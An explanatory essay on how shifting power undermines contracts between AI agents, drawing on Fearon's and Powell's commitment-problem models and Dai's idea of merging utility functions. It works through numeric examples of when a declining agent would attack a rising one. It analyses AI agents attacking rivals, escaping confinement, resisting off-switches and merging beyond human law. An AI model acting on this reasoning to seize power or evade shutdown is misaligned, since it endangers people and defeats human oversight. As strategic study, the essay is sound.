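# Shifting power and broken contracts between AI agents, and why merging their goals changes the incentives

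## Contracts, enforcement and merged utility functions

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and takes actions to pursue a goal, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Companies and individuals already use agents to buy services, develop software and answer customers, and agents that meet in this work need ways to cooperate. The familiar way is a contract, in which each agent keeps its own goal and promises to do certain things in return for what the other promises. Some writers on advanced AI have proposed that two agents instead replace their separate goals with a single combined one. The choice matters most when one agent is gaining power faster than the other, because a promise that suited both agents when they made it may later stop suiting the stronger one. Much of the theory comes from political scientists, who have long studied this problem between states.

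### Goals, deals and broken promises

Decision theorists use "agent" more broadly, for anything that chooses actions based on what it wants and believes, including people and firms as well as machines. A utility function describes what the agent wants by giving every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an action can usually turn out in several ways, the agent ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. An action with a 90 percent chance of a result worth 10, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected utility of 9, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed result worth 8.

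Present-day language models contain no identifiable utility functions. Omohundro (2008) gave one reason to expect them in more capable systems, arguing that self-improving systems would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He also expected almost all such systems to protect those functions from modification. It is therefore unusual for an agent to agree to a combined goal, and it will do so only if the gain is worth the change, judged by its current goal.

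*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of a person who pays a contractor for a house that will not be ready for over a year. Suppose the house is worth 400,000 dollars to the buyer and costs the contractor 300,000 to build. Any price between those figures leaves both better off than if the house were not built. A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Building at 320,000 and building at 380,000 are both Pareto-efficient, since changing the price helps one side only at the other's expense. Not building is inefficient because both sides would gain from building at either price.

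The contract records what each side has promised, in a form both can read and sign. To renege is to break an agreement because breaking it is now more advantageous than keeping it, as when the builder takes the deposit and leaves for a better-paid job. Enforcement is whatever stops him from leaving or makes it expensive, usually a court that can order him to compensate the family. If the family expects no court to act and has no other way to hold the builder to his promise, it will not pay in advance, and the house is never built although both sides wanted it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer falls through because one of them cannot make its promise believable.

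### Choosing the terms and making them stick

The family and the builder face two separate problems, bargaining and enforcement. Bargaining settles the price, somewhere between $300,000 and $400,000, where each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other gives up. Enforcement makes sure that the builder finishes and the family pays. A good court takes care of enforcement but doesn't settle the price.

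The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that nearly every attempt at a treaty involves both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem. There are many ways to write an arms or trade agreement, and states that would accept any of several versions over none still rank those versions differently. Once they have picked one, each may gain by cheating on parts of it. Earlier theorists had instead sorted international issues into types. They thought some resembled a coordination game, in which the parties mainly need to settle on the same option, and others a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when both cheat.

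Fearon's model has two phases. States first bargain over which deal to carry out, then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under that deal. No government can enforce the deal, so the states hold one another to it by threatening to retaliate. Two powers can leave each other's spy satellites alone, for instance, because each knows that if it shot one down, it would lose its own. The threat works only if both expect to keep dealing with each other and care enough about what comes later, a condition the literature calls a long shadow of the future. Fearon added that a long shadow also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms, because they expect to live with those terms for a long time, so the agreement may come late.

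Solving one half of the problem can thus make the other worse, so proposals for cooperation between AI agents need checking for their effects on both enforcing a deal and agreeing on its terms. Merging goals mainly addresses enforcement. Even if two agents can reliably carry out a deal, they still have to decide how much weight each goal gets.

### Agents with no court above them

Courts can handle most of the contracts that AI agents make at present, because the law attributes those contracts to the people or companies that deploy the agents. *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains this rule for English law, in which AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be parties to a contract. The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, has drafted a model law for states to adopt, under which a court may not refuse to enforce a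 contract solely because an automated system formed it.

All this requires an owner whom a court can find and whose money it can reach, and a state stronger than the party it is judging. A sufficiently capable agent might satisfy neither condition. It might control its own resources, run on machines in many countries, or be too powerful for any government to coerce. Even a law that made the agent itself liable might not help. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that a legal obligation does not by itself give an agent a reason to care about breaking it. Two such agents would be in roughly the same position as Fearon's states, with no higher authority to enforce their agreements.

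Reputation can substitute for a court, since a party known for cheating loses future business. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this works only with accurate monitoring and patient players. Wyse and colleagues add that an AI agent may never acquire the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs, because anyone can start up or shut down agents at will. The agents might instead show each other their source code, so that each can see what the other will do. But *Conditional Recall* points out that a reader may be unable to inspect the code fully, and that its owner may change it afterwards.

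Software can also enforce contracts, as a court would. Wyse and colleagues had copies of the same language model play a board game in which each player needed the other's coloured chips to cross certain squares. In one version, the players promised to pay for each other's later moves but could default. In another, they negotiated a contract beforehand and the game's program carried out the promised transfers; a player who had run out of the chips it owed scored zero. Across six models, they found that contracts could improve joint results beyond what ordinary trading achieved. For real transactions, Ciliberto and colleagues propose a stricter checkpoint program that holds the money or documents at stake and lets an agent act on them only after receiving a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract.

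In both designs, the enforcer works because it already controls the things the agents want. The players could not leave the board, and the agent can reach whatever the contract protects only through the checkpoint. For either design to work on an agent with large resources outside the system, that agent would have to agree to such confinement and then lack the power to break out of it.

### Trading or merging

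In *trade or merge?*, a July 2008 message to SL4, a mailing list for discussing superhuman AI, Wei Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge into one company, they avoid some of those costs but increase what economists call agency costs, which arise because the managers and staff who act for the owners have interests of their own and must be supervised for as long as the company exists.

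Dai observed that two AI agents have the same choice, but that a merger might be much more attractive for them. They could build a joint successor, a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and give it all their information and physical assets. The successor has no private interests that need supervising, so the continuing agency costs disappear. The costs of trade disappear too, because the two agents no longer trade with each other. The original agents only have to check once, while they build the successor, that it will pursue the goal they agreed on.

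Dai thought this check much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. That is plausible, since two builders who watch every part go in have to take less on trust than an agent inspecting a finished rival from outside. But he made the claim in passing, without an argument, and whether verification during construction is feasible is a separate question.

He also described how agents that can modify themselves could merge without building anything. They could agree that each will rewrite its own goal so that both maximise the same combined function, while remaining two separate machines. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives some formal support for treating such a pair as one agent. It shows that a case where two agents choose separately but optimise a shared utility function can be modelled as a single decision-maker choosing both actions.

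In mutual rewriting, each agent needs assurance that the other has really changed, a weakness Dai himself recognized. He suggested that a trusted third party might provide this assurance. A large group of agents could find one, but he asked who would fill the role when only two merged groups remain. Two rivals with no third party available start out in that position, so a joint successor is the more promising form of merger for them.

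Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single system to get the most from cooperating. He restated the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. If AIs can keep the peace among themselves by combining their utility functions, he argued, they will not need laws for that purpose, and humans should not count on being protected by laws that AIs maintain for one another. The argument assumes that advanced systems will have goals in a form that someone can isolate and combine.

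### The weighted sum

For two agents A and B, the merged utility function is

U = w·U_A + (1−w)·U_B

U_A and U_B are the numbers that A's and B's original utility functions give to an outcome. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much A's goal counts, and B's goal has weight 1−w. U is the resulting score, and whatever system carries out the merger chooses the actions with the highest expected U. It serves only A at w = 1 and only B at w = 0. For any weight in between, the outcome with the highest U is Pareto-efficient, because an alternative that was better for one agent and no worse for the other would have a higher U.

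The weight has a meaning only once the agents have fixed the scales of their utility functions. Multiplying U_A by ten would not change any choice A makes on its own, but it would make A's goal count ten times as much in the sum.

The weight is not a share of the proceeds either. In a passage that the Alignment Forum's entry on *Values handshakes* quotes, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines one superintelligence that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip maker would win a war with 60 percent probability, so they avoid the war by rewriting themselves into a successor that pursues the two products in a 60-40 mix. One advantage over dividing the universe is that the successor can put each resource to the use it suits best. But if the 60-40 mix is read as weights in U, and every clip and every tack is worth one unit to its maker, a clip adds 0.6 to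 U and a tack adds 0.4. The successor then makes only clips wherever the same material is equally good for both, and makes tacks only where the material yields more than 1.5 times as many tacks as clips. A real mixture requires something more, such as goals for which each additional item is worth less than the one before.

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, raised a related difficulty. Suppose each of two AIs gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes its favourite item, and nothing otherwise. They cannot both succeed. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever item had the slightly better chance. The other AI would foresee this and should refuse to merge unless its own goal got close to an even chance.

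Differing beliefs can have the same effect. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 units to each AI, and an attempt costs a dollar that would bring 2 units elsewhere. On its own, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying, so it goes ahead. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, expect 1.35 units, and not try, so the original AIs would again decline to merge. The weighted sum is the standard proposal for a merger and the right starting point, but agents with certain goals or beliefs would reject it.

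### Two agents, one of them growing faster

Agents A and B represent any two rivals that would gain from cooperating and have no court above them. B is stronger today, but A is improving faster, and both know it. They could sign a contract whose terms reflect their present strength, build a joint successor, or each rewrite its own goal to match the other's. Any of these may look acceptable when they agree to it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, counts shifts in power among the main reasons why a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting can still fail, and political scientists have modeled the reasoning formally. What happens to each of these arrangements once A has outgrown B?

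## Why a shift in power breaks a contract

A contract between A and B can fail well before A becomes stronger than B, because B can already predict what A will want to do at that point. The political scientists who explained this began with the more general question of why two sides ever fight. Fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, so they could always do better by agreeing in advance on the division they expect a fight to produce and sharing what the fight would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, complained that most scholars had shown only that a state expected to gain by fighting, and had not explained why it could not gain more by settling.

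### Why some deal always beats a fight

In Fearon's illustration, two parties are dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Both parties do better by splitting the money than by fighting if each gets between $30 and $70. That range is $40 wide, exactly the combined cost of the fight. Changing the odds moves the range without closing it. If one party would win 80 percent of the time, fighting is worth $60 to that party and nothing to the other, so any split that gives the stronger one between $60 and $100 suits both. The stronger party therefore gets better terms, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

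The result rests on three assumptions. The parties must recognise that there is one true probability of winning, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither can prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to getting half for certain. They must also be able to divide the prize finely enough to reach a split within the range.

### Secrets, indivisible prizes and broken promises

Suppose each party to the $100 dispute is sure that it would win. Each then values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this has to come from private information, facts that one side has and the other lacks. Sharing those facts is difficult because, as Fearon points out, each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide it.

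He illustrates this with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese were better informed, because their intelligence service understood Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. They could not use this knowledge to negotiate a better settlement, because the Russians had no reason to believe unsupported claims, and a convincing account of the Japanese war plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

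A prize that nobody can divide seems to offer another explanation for war. A quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian war, and two princes could not share the throne. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it explained many wars, since states can usually add money, link one issue to another, or take turns. He noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among themselves.

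The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), went further and argued that an indivisible prize never explains a war on its own. Suppose a fight would give A the prize with probability p and destroy a fraction d of its value. A lottery that gives A the prize with the same probability destroys nothing, so both sides prefer it to fighting. They don't hold the lottery because the loser could reject the result and fight anyway. Powell compares this to arbitration, which spares two companies the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court. He therefore counts indivisible prizes as a kind of commitment problem.

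Better information can settle a disagreement about who is stronger, but it can't solve a commitment problem, where B may refuse the deal precisely because it accurately foresees what A will be able to do. More information can even make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that it was dealing with an adversary whose demands it would not meet. Powell argues at length that the two countries would have fought even if each had fully understood the other, but historians can dispute this because they never had that understanding.

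### The peace that B fears

A preventive attack is one that a declining party makes while it is still strong, to avoid bargaining later from weakness. Fearon found that fear of being attacked later, a common explanation, does not adequately explain such attacks. Fighting will still be wasteful after A, the rising party, has grown stronger, so A will prefer to make demands and have B, the declining party, give way. And because A is weak today, it has good reason to offer B concessions now and in the future to keep B from attacking.

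The problem is that A's promised concessions fall due when A is strong, and by then A can get more by refusing to make them. In Fearon's account, B attacks because it expects a bad peace. He gives the example of the Gulf War. If Iraq had taken Kuwait and perhaps Saudi Arabia, its control of so much oil would have given it great leverage over the United States, whose economy depended on oil. That prospect was enough of a reason to fight, even if nobody in Washington thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States.

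A's incentive to renege comes from its situation, whatever A intended when it signed. The argument doesn't require A to be greedy, deceitful or unpredictable. Each side understands the other's motives perfectly and knows that the other would like to avoid a war.

Fearon also applied the argument to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy there, and Austria would have had to tolerate it. The promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thought that fear of Russia's growth mainly made German leaders more willing to risk war, and he did not conclude that the problem alone caused it. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

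### What A can credibly promise

Powell turned this reasoning into a general test. In his model, two parties divide a stream of benefits, one unit per period, such as the yearly income from a resource they both claim. Neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can stop bargaining at any time and use force, or some other form of power, to secure an expected share of the whole stream, but this destroys part of it. The amount each could secure this way changes over time.

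That amount is an agent's lock-in value, written M_A(t) for A and M_B(t) for B at time t. Powell calls it the minmax payoff. No agreement can hold an agent below its lock-in value, because the agent can always get that much by itself. The bargaining surplus is the total to be divided minus the sum of the two lock-in values. A shift in power is a change in one lock-in value relative to the other.

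Benefits that arrive later count for less. The discount factor δ gives the present worth of one unit received a period from now, so with δ = 0.95 a unit next period is worth 0.95 today and a unit the period after that about 0.90. The whole stream is then worth

V = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ) = 20

Suppose A and B are dividing a total of 20, and a war between them would destroy 20 percent of it and give the remaining 16 to the winner. A would win with probability 0.3 if they fought today, and with probability 0.7 from the next period onward. Their lock-in values today, which are their expected payoffs from fighting now, are 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 for A and 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 for B. These add up to 16, so avoiding war leaves a surplus of 4. If they split the surplus equally, A would get 6.8 and B would get 13.2, which is 2 more for each than fighting today.

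A contract that gave B 66 percent of the income in every period and A 34 percent would produce exactly these values. But in the next period, keeping the contract is still worth 6.8 to A, while fighting is now worth 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, so A would gain by reneging. A probably wouldn't have to fight, because B's lock-in value will have dropped to 4.8 and B would rather accept new terms than fight.

Could A save the deal by paying B earlier? The most it can give up today is the whole of today's unit. From the next period on, there will again be a stream worth 20 to divide, of which A will be able to secure 11.2 by force. B has no reason to believe a promise that would leave A with less than that, so A can credibly promise at most 20 − 11.2 = 8.8 of the later stream. Discounted by one period, this is worth 0.95 × 8.8 = 8.36 today. Together with today's unit, the best credible offer comes to 9.36.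 In general it is

1 + δ[V − M_A(t+1)]

B can get 11.2 by attacking now, so it attacks. The war leaves A with an expected 4.8. Both would have preferred a settlement that gave A 6.8 and B 13.2.

The same comparison gives Powell's condition. B attacks if M_B(t) is greater than 1 + δ[V − M_A(t+1)]. Today's unit plus the discounted value of the later stream is the whole stream, so 1 + δV equals V, and the inequality becomes

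M_B(t) > V − δM_A(t+1)

Moving the terms around and subtracting M_A(t) from both sides gives

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side measures how far power shifts towards A in one period, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. In the example, the shift is 0.95 × 11.2 − 4.8 = 5.84 and the surplus is 4. The difference, 1.84, is how much A's best offer falls short of what B can get by attacking.

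A is like a borrower with excellent prospects but no collateral. The whole stream is more than enough to compensate B, but only one unit of it exists today, and nobody will enforce a claim on the rest. If A had assets worth another 1.84 that it could hand over immediately, without weakening B's position or its own, the deal would survive.

### How large a shift the deal can bear

The same arithmetic gives the point at which the deal fails. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to q and stays there, A's best credible offer is 20 − 0.95 × 16 × q. This is at least 11.2 if q is at most about 0.58, so B could accept a rise to 0.55 but not to 0.6.

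Agreement is easier when war would destroy more. If fighting destroyed 30 percent of the stream instead of 20, both B's lock-in value today and A's lock-in value next period would be 9.8. A could then credibly offer B 20 − 0.95 × 9.8 = 10.69, which is more than 9.8, so the rise in A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 would not cause war. The two can avoid war if fighting would destroy more than about 27 percent of the stream. For agents who hardly discount the future, Powell gives a simpler test, in which war is certain when the rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. With d at 0.2, any sudden rise of more than 0.25 leads to war.

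These limits are the most generous, because they apply when B gets the whole surplus once A has grown. This happens if B makes take-it-or-leave-it offers in every period, as in the version of the preventive war game that Powell analyses. B then offers A just enough to stop it from fighting, 11.2 in the example, and keeps 8.8. In Fearon's version the rising side makes the demands, and it would leave B with only 4.8. B's best result from waiting is then 1 + 0.95 × 4.8 = 5.56, far below the 11.2 it expects from fighting now. Under those rules the deal fails if A's chance of winning rises above about 0.33. If the two sides split the later surplus equally, the limit is about 0.45. So when Powell's condition holds, no way of sharing the later surplus can prevent war, but war may also break out when it doesn't hold.

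Fearon noticed that B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have less reason to attack now. In the example, such a threat could hold A down to its lock-in value, which would raise the limit from 0.33 back to 0.58. It would not help at 0.7, where A does better by fighting than under any contract B could accept.

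### Slow growth can also cause war

Powell describes the danger as one of large, rapid shifts. The political scientist Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that a slow shift can also lead to war if it goes on for long enough.

Suppose A's chance of winning climbs from 0.3 to 0.7 in four steps of 0.1. In the first step, A's lock-in value rises from 4.8 to 6.4, and the shift as Powell measures it is 0.95 × 6.4 − 4.8 = 1.28. That is well below the surplus of 4, and the later shifts are slightly smaller, so the deal looks safe when each period is judged separately.

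B, however, has to consider the whole path. At best, it can take the entire unit in each of the four periods while A is growing, which is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86, or about 3.71. After that, A can secure 11.2 by force, so B can get at most the remaining 8.8, which is worth about 7.17 when discounted over four periods. The total is about 10.88, less than the 11.2 B can get by attacking today. Waiting one period and then attacking is also worse for B, which would get only 1 + 0.95 × 9.6 = 10.12 even if it took the whole first unit.

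The one-period test misses this because it assumes that A might accept as little as 6.4 in the next period, the value it could lock in then. If the peace lasts, A will not accept so little, because it can wait three more periods and then lock in 11.2, a prospect already worth about 9.60 to it in the next period. A's ability to demand more once it has grown therefore limits what it can credibly promise at the start.

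The longer the growth takes, the more B can collect before the final balance of power arrives. The table shows the same rise, from 0.3 to 0.7, over different numbers of periods, still assuming that B collects the surplus.

| Periods the rise takes | Rise per period | Largest one-period shift (surplus: 4) | Most B can get by waiting (needs 11.2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 5.84 | 9.36 | B attacks |
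| 2 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 9.89 | B attacks |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 10.88 | B attacks |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 11.33 | Peace holds |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 12.57 | Peace holds |

Only the one-period rise meets Powell's condition, yet B also attacks when the rise takes two or four periods. How long the rise must take for peace to hold depends on how much B cares about the future. With δ at 0.99, it would have to take 24 periods instead of five, because a patient B gives more weight to the long stretch when A is stronger. The required length also depends, as before, on who makes the offers. If A took all the surplus at every stage, B would attack even if the rise took eight periods, and peace would require at least 14.

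### One mechanism for several kinds of war

Powell argues more broadly that his condition covers three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon had described separately. The worked example is of the first kind, preventive war, in which one side gains power from a source outside the bargain, such as a faster-growing economy.

A second kind arises when attacking first improves the odds of winning. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two agents are equally strong and fighting again destroys 20 percent of the prize. If each wins with probability 0.65 when it strikes first, attacking first is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize. No peaceful division can give both agents that much, because the two shares would add up to 1.04. If striking first wins with probability only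 0.6, each agent needs just 0.48, which leaves a narrow range of deals both would accept.

A first-strike advantage doesn't look like a shift in power, since neither agent is growing. Powell saw that choosing to negotiate creates one, because an agent that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, and at that moment the rival's lock-in value rises. For agents who are patient enough, his condition gives the same limit as the direct calculation. Fearon doubted that leaders often face the extreme case where no peaceful division is possible. Even in July 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not reason that one side would always attack whatever they agreed. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

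The third kind appears when the thing being divided is a source of power. Territory is the usual example, and Powell uses the Golan Heights. A small concession makes the other side stronger, and it may then ask for more. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it did not trust him to stop there. Both governments would probably have liked to avoid the war that followed.

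Fearon found that such concessions need not lead to war if the parties can transfer the source of power in small enough pieces. War requires a jump, where even the smallest possible transfer changes the odds sharply, as when a mountain pass changes hands. Powell calculated how big the jump must be when fighting destroys a fixed share of the prize. If the side losing ground makes the offers, fighting is certain only when the jump exceeds d/(1−d), or 0.25 with the figures used here. If the side gaining ground makes them, any jump is enough to cause fighting when the agents are patient enough. Bargaining power protects the side losing ground against the shift, which is also why the limits in the A and B example depended so heavily on who made the offers.

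The same problem can arise from conflict within one of the parties. A governing faction may choose war over a settlement that would be better for its country if winning the war would help it stay in office. The rival faction would be willing to promise compensation for accepting the settlement, but once in power it would have no reason to keep that promise. This can happen even if neither state is growing. A contract between A and B could fail in the same way if A were an organisation with competing parts instead of a single agent with one goal.

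Powell also identifies a cause of war that involves no shift in power, which is the expense of staying strong enough to deter an attack. His basic model leaves this expense out. In 1953, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. If two states are very patient, and arming against each other forever uses up a larger share of their resources than a war would destroy, at least one of them will prefer to fight. A contract that relies on mutual deterrence can therefore be at risk even if neither A nor B is growing, and a shift in power can add to that risk.

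### How fighting is supposed to end the problem

In all these examples, one side wins everything that is left, and there is no one to bargain with afterwards. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most real wars do not end this way. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended short of total military victory for one side. If a shift in power caused such a war, we still need to explain why the two sides could make a deal at the end that had been impossible at the start.

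They argue that a theory of war should explain how war ends as well as how it begins, and that fighting should remove whatever cause the theory names. Private information easily meets this requirement, because battles show both sides how strong they are. The commitment problem, as Fearon and Powell had presented it, did not meet it. If B attacked, did some damage and agreed to a truce, and A then went back to growing, B would face the same prospect as before, and both would be poorer for the fighting.

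In their own answer, Leventoğlu and Slantchev treat a war as a series of battles. Each battle uses up both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse. The two can negotiate before every battle, but the result binds neither of them, and a side can use what it gained in a settlement to resume the war. The shift in power comes from surprise, because a side that attacks while the other is holding back runs no risk of collapsing in that battle.

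Peace then depends on the threat of a long war against anyone who breaks it. But both sides would want to settle soon after a surprise attack, so neither can convincingly threaten to fight on long enough to deter one. The temptation to attack is stronger when there is a great deal left to win. As the battles consume resources, there is less to gain from a surprise attack, until the threats each side can credibly make are enough to protect a settlement. In this account, fighting solves the commitment problem by shrinking the shift in power that caused it, but both sides may end up with less than they would have had if they had conceded the whole prize before the war.

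The model was built for surprise attacks, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect it to have broader implications because other kinds of shift work through the same mechanism. Steady growth is a harder case because fighting can use up A's and B's present resources without affecting whatever makes A improve faster. Unless the war destroyed that too, or the two could agree on limits to A's growth, B would have the same fear again after a truce. In the worked example, B attacks because it expects a war to secure 11.2, while A can credibly offer only 9.36. If B expected A to survive the attack and recover, so that fighting secured less than 9.36, B would do better to take A's offer and accept that the terms will get worse.

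## What differs when the parties are rapidly improving AI agents

In the worked example, whether B attacks depends on how far and how soon A's chance of winning rises, how much a fight destroys, and how heavily both agents weigh the future. B also has to know that A is growing. Between states, these quantities usually change over years, and officials can estimate them roughly from populations, industries and armies. For AI agents, some of them could be far outside the range seen in past wars. States also rarely have to ask whether the party that signed an agreement is the same party that must keep it, but this question comes up constantly with new versions of an AI system.

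### Where a jump in power could come from

Goldstein applied the bargaining model to a possible war between AI systems and humanity, with humanity as the declining side. He expects the AI side to keep gaining power for three reasons. A model's accuracy improves predictably as developers train it with more data and computing power, which gives them a financial incentive to keep spending. Some abilities have also appeared suddenly as models grew, after smaller models had failed at the task. AI systems also increasingly help to build better AI systems, so each improvement could speed up the next.

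Only relative growth matters between two AI agents. If A and B both train with ten times the computing power and gain equally, neither one's lock-in value need change. Self-improvement matters more because future growth then depends on present skill at AI research. A could be a newer agent that is very good at it but has few machines and little money, while B has plenty of both. They would then start in the same positions as in the example, and there would be a reason to expect A to catch up with B and overtake it.

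Steady improvement in a basic skill can produce a sudden jump in an agent's power when only complete success counts. Suppose that breaking into a well-defended system takes ten steps, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds in about 11 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds in about 60 percent.

Goldstein counts such jumps among the most dangerous shifts, citing Fearon's argument that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining through a continuous shift. But Fearon was considering concessions that the parties can make in small pieces, whereas A's growth comes from outside the bargain. The four-step example showed that this kind of growth can also end in war when it is smooth.

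Some disputes between AI agents would nevertheless be about the sources of power. Goldstein's examples are whether an AI may improve itself and whether it must accept an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a little improvement would bring a little more power. That seems too pessimistic if a limit on improvement can hold. In the worked example, B could accept a rise in A's chance of winning to about 0.58, so a permit for limited growth might suit both. But A would be stronger, and probably better at AI research, when the permit came up for renewal.

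### How fast the shift would be

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. At these rates, the first length would grow about 17-fold in a year and the second about sevenfold.

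Nobody knows how to convert task length into a chance of winning a fight. As an illustration, if each agent's chance equals its share of their combined strength, and A's strength doubles every four months while B's doubles every twelve, A's chance would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in about 15 months.

To see whether B could tolerate that, let D be the present value of one unit of income received when A has finished growing. At best, B collects everything until then and leaves A with its lock-in value of 11.2 afterwards. B prefers waiting to an immediate attack only if

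20 − 11.2 × D ≥ 11.2

which means that D can be at most about 0.79. An agent that discounts the future by 5 percent a year reaches that figure after 4.7 years. If A's rise takes 15 months, B would have to discount by about 18 percent a year. Meeting more often to renegotiate would not help, because D depends on how long the growth takes and not on how many rounds of bargaining fit into it.

An AI agent's patience would depend on its goal. An agent that cares about the distant future and does not expect to wear out has little reason to discount it, so D stays close to 1 even if A grows slowly. An agent that expects to be shut down in a few months, and does not care what happens afterwards, has little reason to attack for the sake of later years. Such an agent would therefore be less prone to preventive attacks, but threats of future retaliation would also do less to hold it to a deal.

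A faster shift in power also leaves fewer alternatives to fighting. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who observed that a rapid shift gives the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or come to terms with its rival. B might be able to obtain more machines or copy A's research methods if it had three years, but in three months it may have to either attack or accept a worse deal.

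### Leads that change hands

In the worked example, power moves from B to A once and stays there, but the lead among AI models has changed repeatedly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 lead changes from February 2024 through June 2026 on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks.

The agent that leads on the index may not be the most powerful. An agent's lock-in value also depends on the machines and money it controls, how many copies of it are running, and who would defend it. For example, the highest-scoring model could be running on a rival's hardware. Counting lead changes also ignores how large each lead was, and a tiny difference in score might not affect the outcome of a fight.

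Suppose, though, that power did swing back and forth, so that A and B took turns at being stronger. The leader today can secure 16 × p by fighting, where p is its chance of winning and 16 is what the war leaves. If the other agent leads in the next period with the same chance, it will be able to secure as much then. Both can get what they could take by force only if

16p + 0.95 × 16p ≤ 20

so no contract can hold if p is greater than about 0.64. Taking turns does not protect two agents whose leads are large, since each leader knows that its advantage is about to disappear.

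Smaller swings are less likely to cause war than a steady climb. If A's chance of winning moves between 0.45 and 0.55 indefinitely, the agents can always find a division that both prefer to war. The four-step climb ended in war even though its steps were no larger. Short leads may also make force less useful. A leader that expects to be overtaken in seven weeks gains little from an attack that takes three months to succeed, and it has some reason to treat the weaker side well, because it will soon be the weaker side itself.

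### What a fight would cost two pieces of software

A fight between AI agents might destroy much less than the 20 percent of the prize assumed in the worked example. Goldstein suggests that conflict with AI may be mainly digital, over important information or control of large parts of the internet, and an agent might take over its rival's accounts and machines intact. If war destroyed only 5 percent of the prize, B could accept a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.3 to at most about 0.37, instead of 0.58.

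The cost of war may also fall as A grows and the gap in power widens. Goldstein excludes AI systems far stronger than humanity from his analysis because, he says, bargaining models do not apply to humans who step on anthills. Suppose a war today would destroy 20 percent of the prize, but a war after A has grown would destroy only 5 percent. A could then demand more later, and the highest chance of A winning that B could tolerate would drop from 0.58 to about 0.49. Both figures assume that B collects the whole surplus.

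Copies complicate this. An agent that keeps backups in several places may lose less in a war, which seems to make fighting more attractive. But if its rival has backups too, winning is also worth less. Suppose that the loser's surviving copies always keep a fifth of what the war leaves, so that the winner gets 12.8 of the 16 and the loser 3.2. B's expected payoff from attacking today is then

0.7 × 12.8 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 9.92

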